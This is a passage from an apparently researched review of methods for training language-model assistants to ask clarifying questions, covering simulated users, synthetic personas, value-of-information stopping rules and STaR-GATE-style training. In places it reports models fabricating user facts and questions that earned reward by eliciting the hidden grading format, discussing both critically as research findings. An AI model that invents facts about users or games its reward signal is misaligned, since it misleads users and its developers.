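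OPEN is also limited to the ten features that GPT-4 chose before the conversation began. If a list for pasta recipes covered price, cooking time and spice but not meat, no series of comparisons could reveal that the user was vegetarian. Even with meat on the list, adding up weights is a poor way to represent a rule like "no meat". Suppose the user's weights are −3 for meat and +2 each for quick dishes and baked dishes. A quick baked lasagne with meat then scores +1, and OPEN would recommend it over a dish that scores zero. A larger penalty would help, but enough attractive features could still outweigh it.

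*GUIDE* (2026) describes a system that tries to get around this. It also ranks questions by expected information gain, but it stores rules, including conditional ones, separately from the weights, and can ask about a rule when a highly ranked option would break it. The system accepts statements in the user's own words and uses them to update the same set of beliefs.

### Using what other people prefer

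OPEN has very little information about a new user's weights until she starts answering. But preferences tend to go together. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so one answer can be evidence about several preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* presents CAPE, a method that learns these patterns from other people before questioning a new user.

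The test questions covered medicine, mathematics, and social and commonsense reasoning. The correct answer to each is the same for everyone, but people want it explained in different ways. Each question came with 50 invented users, whose complete profiles recorded how much they wanted things like humour, formal definitions or a conversational tone. CAPE considered 15 such criteria per question, but a typical user cared about only two to four, so an assistant that asked about criteria at random would mostly hear that the user had no strong preference.

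CAPE learns offline, before any conversation. For each criterion, it fits a linear regression that predicts a user's rating from whichever of the other 14 ratings are available. The whole model has about 12,000 parameters. When a new user answers a question, CAPE adds the answer to the inputs and updates its predictions for the criteria it hasn't asked about, without retraining.

The paper also describes a version based on types of user, which performed less well but is easier to follow. The assistant assigns a probability to each type and updates it with Bayes' rule after every answer. Suppose half of users are formal and half are casual, and that 90% of formal users and 10% of casual users reject a conversational tone. If a new user rejects it, the probability that she is formal rises from 50% to 90%. If 80% of formal users and 20% of casual users want precise definitions, the probability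 that she wants them rises from 50% to $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$, even though the assistant hasn't asked her about definitions.

CAPE next asks about the criterion on which the user's preference is most uncertain, or the one whose answer would reduce uncertainty most. In one of the paper's examples, CAPE follows up with a question about humour if the user likes a conversational tone, or about formal definitions if the user dislikes it.

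After five questions, GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation based on the predicted profile, and a model judge scored how well it suited the user. On a scale from 0 for a generic explanation to 100 for one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences, CAPE averaged 80.8. An eight-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5. To match CAPE's results, that model needed 2.5 times as many questions in mathematics and 7 times as many in medicine. On the social and commonsense questions, its score after 15 questions was still below CAPE's score after one.

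These savings make CAPE's questions seem more useful than they are. A method that asked nothing and assumed every user had average preferences scored 75.5 on average, and it beat the model trained by reinforcement learning on three of the four sets of questions. CAPE's five questions added only about five points to what population data alone achieved.

Choosing the questions carefully added even less. CAPE did as well with five chosen questions as with six random ones. When the researchers removed the links between preferences, extra questions hardly helped, so most of CAPE's gain over the average came from inferring preferences it had not asked about. Such inference is useful to a developer who already has complete profiles of many people. Getting those profiles from real users would mean long questionnaires. The simulated users in these tests also gave short, consistent answers, which real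 users may not.

### When to stop asking

GATE and OPEN asked questions for five minutes, and CAPE always asked five questions, regardless of what the user said. A common alternative is to keep asking until the assistant is confident enough, say 80% sure. In the pasta example, this rule would make the assistant ask about the user's favourite colour, because it is only 50% sure what that is. A lower threshold would avoid this question but might also skip the one about diet.

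A better rule, based on an idea older than language models, compares the value of a question with the effort of answering it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites Eric Horvitz's design principles for interactive systems, which recommend using dialogue to resolve important uncertainties while considering the burden it places on the user. If answering each question takes $c$ points of effort, the assistant should ask the question with the highest $\mathrm{VoI}(q) - c$, and stop when no question has a positive result. With $c = 0.5$, asking about diet gives a net gain of 4.5 points. Asking about spice would lose 0.4 points and asking about colour 0.5, so the assistant should ask about diet and then write the recipe.

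*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model estimated the probability of each thing the user might want, then estimated how each possible answer to a question would change those probabilities. To keep the number of answers manageable, it asked only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing a medical condition, recommending a flight and shopping online. A correct diagnosis scored ten times as much as a correct animal, so with the same penalty per question, the rule justified more questions about a patient than about an animal.

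The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers tuned the alternatives, such as confidence thresholds and fixed numbers of questions, separately for each condition. In a test that combined the animal and medical tasks, Gemini scored 5.01 with the rule when the penalty per question was 0.05, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. But with a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. With accurate estimates, the rule should on average do at least as well as never asking, because it selects a question only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. Gemini's estimates of how much the answers would help were probably too high.

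The rule also looks only one question ahead. Suppose the user's answers about diet are right 80% of the time, and she has just said that she is vegetarian. Asking only one more equally unreliable question has no value, because even a contradictory answer would put the assistant back at 50/50, with no reason to change its choice. But the assistant could ask a second question and, if the answers conflict, a third. If her errors are independent, going by the majority reduces the chance of a mistake from 20% to 10.4%, which is worth 0.96 points. The third question is needed only 32% of the time, so the extra questions reduce the score by an average of $1.32 \times 0.5 = 0.66$ points. The plan is therefore worthwhile, but an assistant following the rule would stop after the first answer.

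How much a mistake matters also depends on how easily the user can correct it. If the assistant has only written a recipe, the vegetarian can read it and reply that she doesn't eat meat, which takes little more effort than answering a question. If it has already ordered the ingredients, the mistake is harder to undo. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes these corrections in the calculation. With its method, REVOIR, the assistant asks a question only if it expects a better result, after accounting for the downsides, than from acting now and possibly being corrected.

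On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, methods designed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections. In tests with a smaller model, it was the only method that reduced the total number of questions and corrections this way. Models that reasoned without REVOIR's explicit calculation rarely asked questions, and generally asked fewer when given more time to think.

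Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks, where simulated users had hidden preferences such as using non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when its prompt included other users' preferences as examples. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44%, while asking roughly five times as many as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked questions did about six points worse than REVOIR.

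It is still unclear how to measure the user's effort. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that this is a simplification. REVOIR counts words and applies no penalty until a message exceeds a set length. A person's patience also depends on what else she is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that work on several tasks for one person. A question about one task uses attention that another task may need, so an agent may do better to search for the missing information itself or continue with other work while it waits for a reply.

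## Building the personas, the tasks and the simulated answers

A model can also learn by practice which questions are worth asking, usually in conversations with simulated users.

### Why developers simulate users

Training an assistant to ask questions takes many conversations. Andukuri and colleagues ran ten for every pairing of a persona with a request, or 125,000 in each round of training. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, about an assistant that asks people what images they want, used about 150,000. In a later test, 76 real people had six conversations each with the assistant and earned about \$11 for 45 minutes' work. At that rate, 150,000 conversations would take 18,750 hours and cost about \$275,000. Few university groups could pay that much, but a company with millions of users could, so for the company the money saved by simulating people is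 mostly a convenience.

It is harder to get real people to repeat the same conversation. Training compares several conversations that start from the same request to see which questions worked best. The image researchers ran 32 at a time. A real cook who discussed the same dinner 32 times would get bored and start answering questions before the assistant asked them, but a simulated user has no memory of the other conversations.

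Developers may also hesitate to try out a half-trained model on people. This is a good reason in medicine or emotional support, where a clumsy question or bad advice could hurt someone, but a weak one for recipes, where developers can pay willing people to answer dull questions. Privacy restrictions also limit how Amazon can train on its customers' conversations, and the available data cover too few topics, according to Parveen, Kang and colleagues in *Accelerating Personalization Signal Learning via Synthetic Data*.

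The best reason to simulate users is that developers know exactly what a simulated user wants, so they can score what the assistant finds out. Real people can't supply a full list of their hidden preferences, as participants in Li and colleagues' study discovered when they saw the test articles. The image researchers started with detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into details, hid some of them and turned the rest into a short request. In one example, the request mentions a caution sign, and the eight hidden details include the horse and buggy on the sign and the blue sky behind it. The score is the share of hidden details that appear in the assistant's final description, so six out of eight would earn 0.75.

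Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, did something similar with real requests to a commercial assistant, from users who had agreed to share their data. They began with more than 100,000 requests, kept 4,930 that contained enough detail, then removed information from them. For example, a request for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications became "Help me work on this article".

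Exact scoring therefore doesn't require an invented person. But hiding parts of a real text can only test for what the writer thought to include. People who write out every detail may also want different things from people who type six words.

Zhang and colleagues consider it too expensive to run a simulated user at every step of training, so their method generates the conversations once, in advance.

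### The STaR-GATE dataset

Andukuri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write 110 personas, each under ten sentences long. Each time, they showed it two examples picked at random from 21 existing personas, which they had checked for violence and profanity. They took the requests from the user's side of the first 550 conversations in an open dataset, where people ask which wine goes with steak, how to reach their Congressman and how to prepare for a job interview.

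They divided this material into two training sets, each with 250 requests and 50 personas, and a test set with 50 requests and 10 personas. Within each set, every persona makes every request:

$$250 \times 50 + 250 \times 50 + 50 \times 10 = 25{,}500$$

For each of these pairs, GPT-4 also acted as the Oracle and wrote a gold response.

The dataset is less varied than its total suggests. It contains 110 people, and the test set contains ten, so a good test result is better evidence about new requests than about new users. Pairing every person with every request can also produce odd combinations, such as a scientist in the Andes who wants to contact her Congressman.

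The prompt to GPT-4 called for someone who could be "a character in a story with an interesting, complex plot". GPT-4 wrote June, who runs a struggling bistro in Brooklyn and is getting over a bitter breakup, and Reece, a semi-retired criminal profiler who writes crime novels and has an estranged son. Both cook in memory of a beloved grandmother, so GPT-4 repeated itself even when prompted for unpredictable characters.

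Vivid characters are somewhat useful in training, because a model can't do well by assuming that everyone is average. But they aren't a sample of any population, so they can't be used to estimate how often a question would help real users. The biographies also focus on grief and ambition and say little about budgets, free time or how much the person already knows, which would often affect the answer more.

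### Zara's job interview

The scientist in the Andes is Zara, an astrophysicist who grew up on the Croatian coast. She lost her mother early and is slow to open up. Sailing calms her. She once found a message in a bottle and has been exchanging letters with an anonymous stranger ever since. In one of the paper's examples, she asks how to prepare for a job interview.

The Oracle was instructed to use Zara's background where it was useful and to leave out irrelevant parts of her personality. The gold response starts with sensible advice to study the job description, be ready to discuss her latest research and, since she lives somewhere remote, check her internet connection for a video interview. It then advises her to prepare for unexpected questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving", and to find a routine that relaxes her the way sailing does.

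A real Zara would probably appreciate the advice about her connection. The letters add nothing, and a reserved person might be unsettled to find them in an answer about job interviews. The mention of sailing is harmless, but the calming routine would suit anybody. Zara is fictional, so nobody can ask her, and Andukuri and colleagues report no test in which real people judged gold responses based on their own profiles. The gold response shows only what GPT-4 writes when told to personalise an answer.

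This affects what the Questioner learns, because training favours conversations that make the gold response more probable. A question about hobbies brings up sailing, which is in the gold response, so it can earn a reward even if sailing has no bearing on the interview. Asking a real applicant which job she was applying for would help her more, but the persona doesn't mention a job, so the gold response can't be tailored to one.

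When the Questioner did ask about the job, the simulated Zara had to make something up. In one sample conversation, she was applying to lead a team at a private institution with advanced telescopes. In another, she was applying to a renowned research institute that she admired for its supportive environment. In a third, she said instead that the role and industry "aren't defined". These answers could help the Questioner's score only by confirming that she was an astrophysicist.

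A persona written with the request in mind would have avoided the problem. It could include the post Zara wants and her worries about the interview, giving the Questioner something useful to find out.

### Kinds of persona

The simplest personas are little more than roles. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate answers as 14 characters, including a child, a student, a professor and a CEO. They call their choice of characters "somewhat arbitrary", and it affected their results. Their system explained 69% of the variation in the student's ratings but only 44% in the child's, perhaps because the child rated less consistently. When a persona is only a role, the model has to fill in the rest of the person, so the professors it produces are likely to be similar.

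Biographies like Zara's contain more detail, but the model still decides which details to include. *DeepPersona* (2025) calls current synthetic personas "shallow and simplistic". One remedy is to draw some of the content at random. Parveen and colleagues sampled topics from a tree of more than 1,800 interests and had a model build a profile around them, with 130 attributes covering interests, background and behaviour. One persona is a social worker in Seattle who cycles to a youth centre, likes indie concerts and cares about sustainability. This profile is fuller, but it doesn't specify whether she wants a short recipe or one that explains every step.

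A preference list states this directly. In the data for *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Piotr, who makes and restores stringed instruments in Kraków, asks a question about a psychiatric diagnosis. His list gives the highest rating to grouping the symptoms into recognisable patterns and to letting him take in information at his own pace. A model judge can score an answer against each item without a gold response. But the list can't include wishes that don't fit a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers also removed preferences shared by fewer than three users, so the data can't show how an assistant handles someone with very unusual preferences.

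Developers who need more personas can use an existing collection. *Polypersona* (2025) describes Persona Hub, from Tencent AI Lab, as a billion personas derived from web data, but the public release that *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists has only 200,000. A newer collection, Nemotron-Personas-USA, has a million. *MatrAIx* (2026) has 8.3 billion records, about one for every person alive, and releases a million of them for research.

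Personas in a large collection can still have similar preferences. Persona Hub was built to add variety to synthetic training data in fields such as mathematics and logical reasoning, so its personas may differ more in what they know than in everyday preferences such as what they like to eat. People who leave few traces on the web are also likely to be missing.

Personas based on real people require less invention. *Synthia* (2025) describes personas that a model wrote from users' posts on Bluesky, a social network. It excludes non-English posts, reposts and replies, so the profiles miss how these people talk to others. They also miss anything the users never post about, which might include a nut allergy.

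### Checking who is missing

A developer can design personas to resemble a population from the start. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes software that draws each persona's age, gender, education, occupation and income from census data, so that combinations of these traits, such as young, low-paid teachers, are as common among the personas as in reality. A language model then writes the rest of the profile, including details such as diet that the census data don't determine.

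Matching the rest is difficult because no dataset covers everything about the same people. One survey might record income and another diet, so neither shows which diets go with which incomes. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) argues that this fragmentation makes it impossible to reconstruct realistic personas from existing data.

A developer can also check the personas by giving them a questionnaire that real people have answered. On a standard personality test, the simulated citizens in *DeepPersona* came 17% closer to real national results than those from a simpler method. For a recipe assistant, a questionnaire about food would be a better check.

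Small sets of personas will miss some preferences even if the developer draws them fairly. If 5% of users are vegetarian, a random sample of ten people has a $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ chance of including none. With 110 people this falls to 0.4%, but the sample still has about a one-in-three chance of missing a trait found in 1% of users. Giving the same people more requests doesn't add the missing traits.

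Including too many people with rare needs can also distort an average, even though it gives the model useful practice with interests that seldom come up. Parveen and colleagues report that their synthetic conversations covered 31% more categories of interest than real customers' data. Suppose that asking about diet improves recipes by 20 points for vegetarians and 2 points for everyone else. If 30% of the personas are vegetarian but only 5% of real users are, the average improvement is 7.4 points for the personas and 2.9 for real users. A developer who knows the real share can correct for this by weighting the groups to match it.

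### What the simulated user may say

The persona determines what the simulated user wants, and the instructions she is given determine how much of it she reveals. She should answer only what the assistant asks and invent nothing.

Suppose a cook has four hidden preferences: no meat, no mushrooms, a low budget and half an hour to cook. One assistant asks, "Is there anything your family doesn't eat?" Another asks whether she prefers long or short pasta. If the cook follows the rules, the first assistant learns two of the four preferences and scores 0.5, and the second learns none and scores 0. Training that compares each conversation's score with the average of 0.25 will encourage the first question and discourage the second.

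If she is talkative, she might reply, "Short, please, and we're vegetarian, the children hate mushrooms, money is tight and I only have half an hour." Both assistants would then score 1, so training would favor neither question, and the model could learn that any question will do. Simulated users who volunteer this much can also make test results misleading. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users, who tended to volunteer information and tolerate errors, compared with 63.6% of the time with real people.

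The instructions for STaR-GATE were fairly loose. They told the simulated user to answer "naturally and creatively" in under three sentences and never to answer her own request. They didn't forbid her to volunteer or invent information, which helps explain Zara's changing job applications.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* gives its simulated user stricter instructions. The user answers in one or two short sentences without elaborating. If a question has nothing to do with the listed preferences, the user replies that it has no strong preference, but it may guess an answer that fits its character if the question relates to its background.

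The same researchers created the overly agreeable user mentioned earlier, who went along with false claims about what she had said. In one conversation with her, all five of the model's questions contained such a claim. The stricter instructions forbid the user to make up preferences but don't tell her to correct an assistant that makes them up for her.

A model playing the user may not follow even clear instructions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* told its simulated user to give one detail at a time, and only when asked. A model judge then examined 667 answers to each of two trained assistants. The simulated user volunteered only 1–3% of the hidden details it revealed, but 20–31% of its answers revealed two or more. About four-fifths of the details came out when the assistant named a topic, such as the sign, without asking about the particular property,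 so fairly broad questions still drew out details. The judge was the same model that played the user, so it may have missed some of its own tendencies.

A simulated user that is too strict can also distort training. This one was told to deflect open-ended questions, although real people often answer them helpfully. In Li and colleagues' study, open-ended questions about people's reading worked better than asking them to label articles. A model that practises only with guarded users might stop asking open-ended questions.

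Developers also have to decide when the simulated user loses patience. The image researchers created an impatient version who answers at least one question but may stop at any point after that. If the assistant can ask at most $B$ questions, the probability that she answers no more than $b$ of them is

$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

With a limit of four questions, she has a 12.5% chance of stopping after the first and a 35% chance of answering all four. The exponent of 1.5 makes her more likely to stop as the conversation goes on, but the researchers chose it by judgement rather than measuring real users' patience. Her patience also doesn't depend on what the assistant asks, so a pointless question about pasta shapes is no more likely to make her leave than a useful one about her diet.

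## Training a model to ask

Li and colleagues got GPT-4 to ask useful questions by prompting it to. But prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the model doesn't get better with practice. Training could improve it, but researchers have no large collection of ideal questions for a model to imitate. So most researchers let the model try several questions, see which ones lead to good answers, and train it on those.

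### How STaR-GATE works

Andukuri and colleagues named STaR-GATE after GATE and the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a training method from 2022. With STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on problems that have known answers, and developers fine-tune it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. STaR-GATE applies the same method to conversations. A request for a pasta recipe has no single correct answer, so STaR-GATE uses the gold response as the standard.

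The Questioner was Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a larger open model, played the user, and GPT-4 was the Oracle. A round of training went as follows:

1. For every pairing of a persona with a request, the Questioner had ten conversations with the simulated user. Each lasted one, two or three turns, and a turn was one message from the Questioner and one reply.
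2. The original Questioner, from before any training, read each conversation and calculated the log probability of the gold response.
3. The software kept the conversation with the highest score out of each ten.
4. The current Questioner read that conversation and wrote a final answer to the request.
5. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the questions from the best conversations and on these final answers.

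The resulting model became the Questioner for the next round, which used the other training set of personas and requests. Andukuri and colleagues ran three rounds.

Suppose the vegetarian asks for a pasta recipe, and the Questioner has three conversations with her instead of ten. In the first, it asks whether she prefers long or short pasta; in the second, whether there's anything she doesn't eat; and in the third, how much time she has. The original model then assigns the gold response a log probability of −210 after the first conversation, −190 after the second and −205 after the third. The second score is the highest, so the software keeps the question about what she doesn't eat and drops the other two.

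The scores are so far below zero because each one adds up the log probabilities of every token in the gold response. If that response has 150 tokens, the average token has a probability of about 28% after the second conversation and about 25% after the others. Most of the words in a recipe, such as "boil" and "salt", are equally predictable whatever she eats, so the difference in score between a good question and a poor one comes from only a few words.

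Over all requests $t_i$ and personas $u_j$, training tries to maximise

$$J = \sum_i \sum_j \mathbb{E}_{s_{ij}}\big[\log p_{\text{base}}(g_{ij} \mid t_i, s_{ij})\big]$$

where $s_{ij}$ is a conversation, $g_{ij}$ is the gold response and $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability under the original model. The average is over the different conversations the Questioner might have. Because the model that does the scoring never changes, the Questioner can raise its score only through the conversation, and not by becoming better at writing gold responses. It can still be lucky. If the simulated user happens to give a fuller reply in one conversation than in the other nine, the question before that reply gets the credit.

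Fine-tuning normally trains a model to predict every token in a conversation. Here that would teach the Questioner to write the user's replies as well as its own messages. Andukuri and colleagues therefore masked the replies, so the model could read them but was not trained to predict them.

The training included final answers because a model trained only to ask questions may lose the ability to give answers. In the mathematical version of the method, a penalty keeps the model's answers close to those of its previous version. In practice, the researchers instead had the previous version write the answers used to train the new one.

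STaR-GATE teaches a model what to ask but not when to ask. The Questioner's prompt included an instruction never to answer the request and a threat to charge it \$2,000 if it did. The software set the length of each conversation at random and repeated the request at the end to get a final answer.

### What the training achieved

Andukuri and colleagues compared the trained model's final answers with those of the original model, which had also asked questions first. GPT-4 read the persona and both answers and picked the one "more aligned with the user's background and preferences". After two rounds of training, the trained model won 72% of about 300 comparisons. The standard error is roughly 2.6 percentage points, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

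The researchers also tested several changes to the method:

| Version | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 72% after two rounds |
| Mistral 7B plays the user in the test | 65% after two rounds |
| Gemma 7B plays the user in the test | 62% at best, after one round |
| No training on final answers | Falls from round to round |
| Training on gold responses | Falls, then returns to about 50% |
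| Original model writes the final answers | 57% after two rounds, 50% after three |
| Llama 3 8B as Questioner, user and Oracle | 65% after one round |

The Questioner's win rate was lower when models other than Mixtral played the user, so part of what it learned depended on Mixtral. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that Mistral and Gemma may simply be worse at playing people, and they recommend training with several simulated users.

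As the researchers had expected, the model lost the ability to answer when it wasn't trained on final answers. In one example, Zara said she was an astrophysicist preparing for an interview. Instead of answering, the model asked how she planned to highlight her research experience and bring sailing into the conversation.

Training on the gold responses caused a different problem. GPT-4 could see the whole persona when it wrote them, so they contained facts that had never come up in the conversation. The Questioner learned from them to mention things the user hadn't said. It told Zara that she was a writer and advised her to practise with her pet python, Nimbus, although she was not a writer and had no python. Yet the gold responses were slightly more probable after this version's conversations than after the standard version's. The training score measures the conversation, so it doesn't reflect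 whether the final answer is true.

The run with Llama 3 in every role suggests that the Oracle doesn't have to be much stronger than the Questioner. Replacing Llama 3 with GPT-4 as the Oracle raised the win rate by only one point, to 66%.

### Asking better and using the answers better

In one test, the original model wrote the final answers after reading conversations that the trained model had held, so any advantage had to come from better questions. The win rate reached only 57%, and it was back to 50% after the third round. Much of the improvement to 72% therefore came from learning to use what the user had said.

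Andukuri and colleagues give the same explanation, that the original model had never trained on writing answers from a conversation. They don't report the reverse test, in which the trained model would answer from the original model's conversations. That test would show how much of the gain doesn't depend on better questions.

Zara's interview shows both kinds of improvement. The original model asked about the industry, the role and the company culture, then gave her ten tips, including one to dress professionally. The trained model asked about her background, the industry, her strengths and weaknesses, and the company in one message, despite a warning in its prompt not to ask for too much at once. Zara replied that she had trouble explaining her work in simple terms, and the model's first suggestion was to practise doing so. This is better advice, though the simulated Zara had invented the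 weakness.

The log probability of the gold responses rose from round to round. It also rose, though to a much lower level, when the replies in the conversation came from the wrong persona. The rise alone therefore does not show that the questions were getting better at revealing what each person wanted. Andukuri and colleagues point out that the personas overlap, so a reply from June, who owns a bistro, may help with an answer for Reece, who likes to cook. Some of the questions may also have drawn out information that would help with almost any answer.

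GPT-4 wrote the personas and the gold responses and then judged the results, with no human involved. It judged answers by how well they fitted the user's background, so the 72% shows that training made the answers fit GPT-4's personas better, as judged by GPT-4. A real applicant might care more about whether the advice was useful.

### Judging a question by where it leads

Zhang, Knox and Choi attributed models' tendency to guess to the practice of rating single replies. They tested their remedy on factual questions from real Google searches for which human annotators had recorded more than one acceptable answer, and treated each answer as the one a different user expected.

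Suppose three users ask "Who played Annie?", each with a different film in mind. Naming one actress right away satisfies only one of them. Asking "Which film do you mean?" can satisfy all three, because each user names a film and gets the answer for that film. The clarifying question scores 1 and the direct answer scores 1/3. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages unnecessary questions. Training uses DPO to make the higher-scoring reply more probable.

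The same method would solve the problem of the 80 people who prefer lasagne and the 20 who are vegetarian. Serving everyone lasagne satisfies 80 of them, whereas asking about diet first could satisfy all 100.

The researchers fine-tuned three small models to ask clarifying questions, then compared ways of choosing which questions to reinforce. They measured F1, which combines the share of expected answers a model gives with the share of its answers that are right. The scores below are for models that always asked one question, on a test set of 1,960 searches.

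| How the questions were scored | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring, only fine-tuning | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Reward model for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Probability of the expected answer, as in STaR-GATE | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Whether each user got the expected answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

A reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies helped Llama 2 but made little difference to the other two models, which supports the idea that such ratings are poor at identifying useful questions. Scoring by the final answer worked best for all three. Checking whether the answer was right worked better than measuring its probability, although the two were close for Llama 3. This check is harder to use for an assistant that writes recipes, because there is no short correct answer to compare with.

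These scores probably overstate how much a question would help a real person. Asking improved results even on searches with only one acceptable answer, where Llama 2's F1 was 38.3 after a question and 25.4 when it answered directly. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that questions can help with clear requests too. But the simulated user had the expected answer in its prompt. The researchers threw out replies that stated the answer, though other replies may still have hinted at it, which a real person searching for an actress's name couldn't do.

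Deciding when to ask proved harder than deciding what to ask. When Llama 2 could choose between asking and answering, it asked about 56% of the time and its F1 was 24.3, compared with 21.1 when it always answered and 32.8 when it always asked. Its decisions matched human labels of which searches were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, while random decisions matched them 52.1% of the time.

### Learning from bad conversations too

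STaR-GATE discards nine conversations out of ten, so the model never learns which questions to avoid. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2026) keeps the worst conversation as well as the best. In the pasta example, these would be the ones that scored −210 and −190. *TO-GATE* first fine-tunes the model much as STaR-GATE does, then uses DPO to make the question about what the user doesn't eat more probable and the question about pasta shapes less probable. DPO does the same with the final answers written after each conversation, weighting them twice as heavily as the questions.

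The requests and personas came from the same sources as STaR-GATE's, and GPT-4 again wrote the gold responses and did the judging. TO-GATE won 83.2% of its comparisons with the original Mistral model. A model that Dou and Liu trained with STaR-GATE won 73.8%, close to the 72% in the original paper. With Gemma 7B as the Questioner, the win rates were 81.5% for TO-GATE and 77.8% for STaR-GATE. Applying DPO without the fine-tuning stage gave much worse results, perhaps because an untrained Questioner's conversations vary for many reasons unrelated to its questions.

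GPT-4's choices also depended on the order of the answers. It chose STaR-GATE's answer 82% of the time when that answer came first, and 65.7% of the time when it came second. This 16-point gap is bigger than the difference between the two methods. Dou and Liu ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Andukuri and colleagues had put the answers in random order, which removes the bias on average but leaves more noise.

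TO-GATE's win rate fell to 77.5% when Dou and Liu left out the contrast between good and bad questions, but only to 81% when they left out the separate treatment of final answers. The questions therefore seem to matter more in this method than STaR-GATE's test with the original model suggests. But the two results are compatible, because TO-GATE's initial fine-tuning already teaches the model to write answers from a conversation.

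### Removing facts and asking for them back

A model can also learn to ask without practice conversations. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a complete description of what someone likes and remove parts of it. The idea comes from diffusion models, which learn to produce pictures by adding noise to real ones and learning to remove it.

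A language model wrote profiles of people based on their ratings on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. One profile describes someone who likes action films and slapstick, admires Steven Spielberg and has limited interest in animated musicals. Gemini 2.0 sorted the facts in each profile from general to specific and, for each one, wrote a question that it would answer. The software then deleted the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific, until none were left.

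Each deletion produced a training example. If the profile lists genres and themes but its directors have been deleted, the right output is "Are there any specific directors whose movies you enjoy?" If the profile is empty, it is a question about genres. The Questioner, a Gemma 7B model, learned by imitating these questions, so it had no reward to exploit. It also learned to ask in a sensible order, starting with genres and decades and leaving special effects until near the end.

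In the test, Gemma could ask a simulated user up to ten questions, and the researchers compared the profile it built with the real one using ROUGE, a score from 0 to 1 for how much wording two texts share. Training raised the score from 0.40 to 0.68. Keeping the earlier questions in the profile along with the answers reduced repeated questions. This helped the trained model but made the untrained model worse, because the new questions the untrained model asked instead weren't useful.

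The choice of simulated user also mattered here. Gemini sometimes failed to find an answer that was in the profile, and a small model fine-tuned for this role did better. An unanswered question therefore counts against the Questioner even though it may result from a weakness in the simulator.

Recovering a whole profile is a different goal from helping with a request. Someone who wants a film to watch with her children tonight doesn't need to discuss ten aspects of her taste, and a list of directors may be no help. Montazeralghaem and colleagues didn't test whether the recovered profiles led to better recommendations.

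### Rewarding individual questions

In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model, the Questioner, using reinforcement learning that rewarded each question separately. Their data came from DOLOMITES, a set of writing tasks based on 519 templates from 266 professionals in 25 fields. The Questioner saw the goal and the basic facts, such as a request for a Year 2 maths plan and what the pupils already knew. It couldn't see the recommended procedure or the required format, but the simulated user could.

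After each question, the simulated user listed the hidden sentences needed to answer it. The question earned 1 if the user listed any and 0 otherwise. This is much simpler than scoring a long document, and it gives the model feedback at every turn. The Questioner, Qwen 2.5 7B, could ask up to five questions. GPT-4o always wrote the final document, and a model judge checked it against a list of requirements.

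The documents met 65% of the requirements when the trained Questioner asked the questions, compared with 50% for the untrained Qwen and 51% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote the document every time, so the improvement came entirely from the questions. Better questions helped much more clearly here than in STaR-GATE, and one likely reason is that GPT-4o was already good at using the answers. But the researchers derived the requirements from the hidden format, so a question that got the simulated user to repeat the format came close to asking for the grading criteria.

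The improvement also varied by subject. On social science tasks the trained Questioner scored 0.83 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.54, but on technology tasks they scored 0.53 and 0.52.

Huang and colleagues also had three people with graduate-level education compare the trained model with o3-mini on 30 tasks. They preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20%, and the rest were ties. For outlines of the final document, the figures were 50% and 22%. But the raters didn't need the documents themselves, and they were told to prefer questions that would inspire new ideas in a brainstorming session.

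A teacher might judge the questions differently. For the maths plan, the trained model asked how to plan lessons that could adjust to the pupils during class, which is what she had come to the assistant to find out. The simulated user could answer because it had been given the procedure, and the question earned a full reward because the procedure was hidden. STaR-GATE prompted its Questioner not to make users answer their own requests, and this example suggests why such a rule is needed.

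A reward of 1 for any hidden sentence also can't distinguish a question that reveals one small detail from one that settles the whole task. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measure how much each reply helps. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a fixed model to calculate the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ with the user's reply $u_t$ and again with the reply removed. If $h_t$ is the conversation up to that reply, the score for the question is

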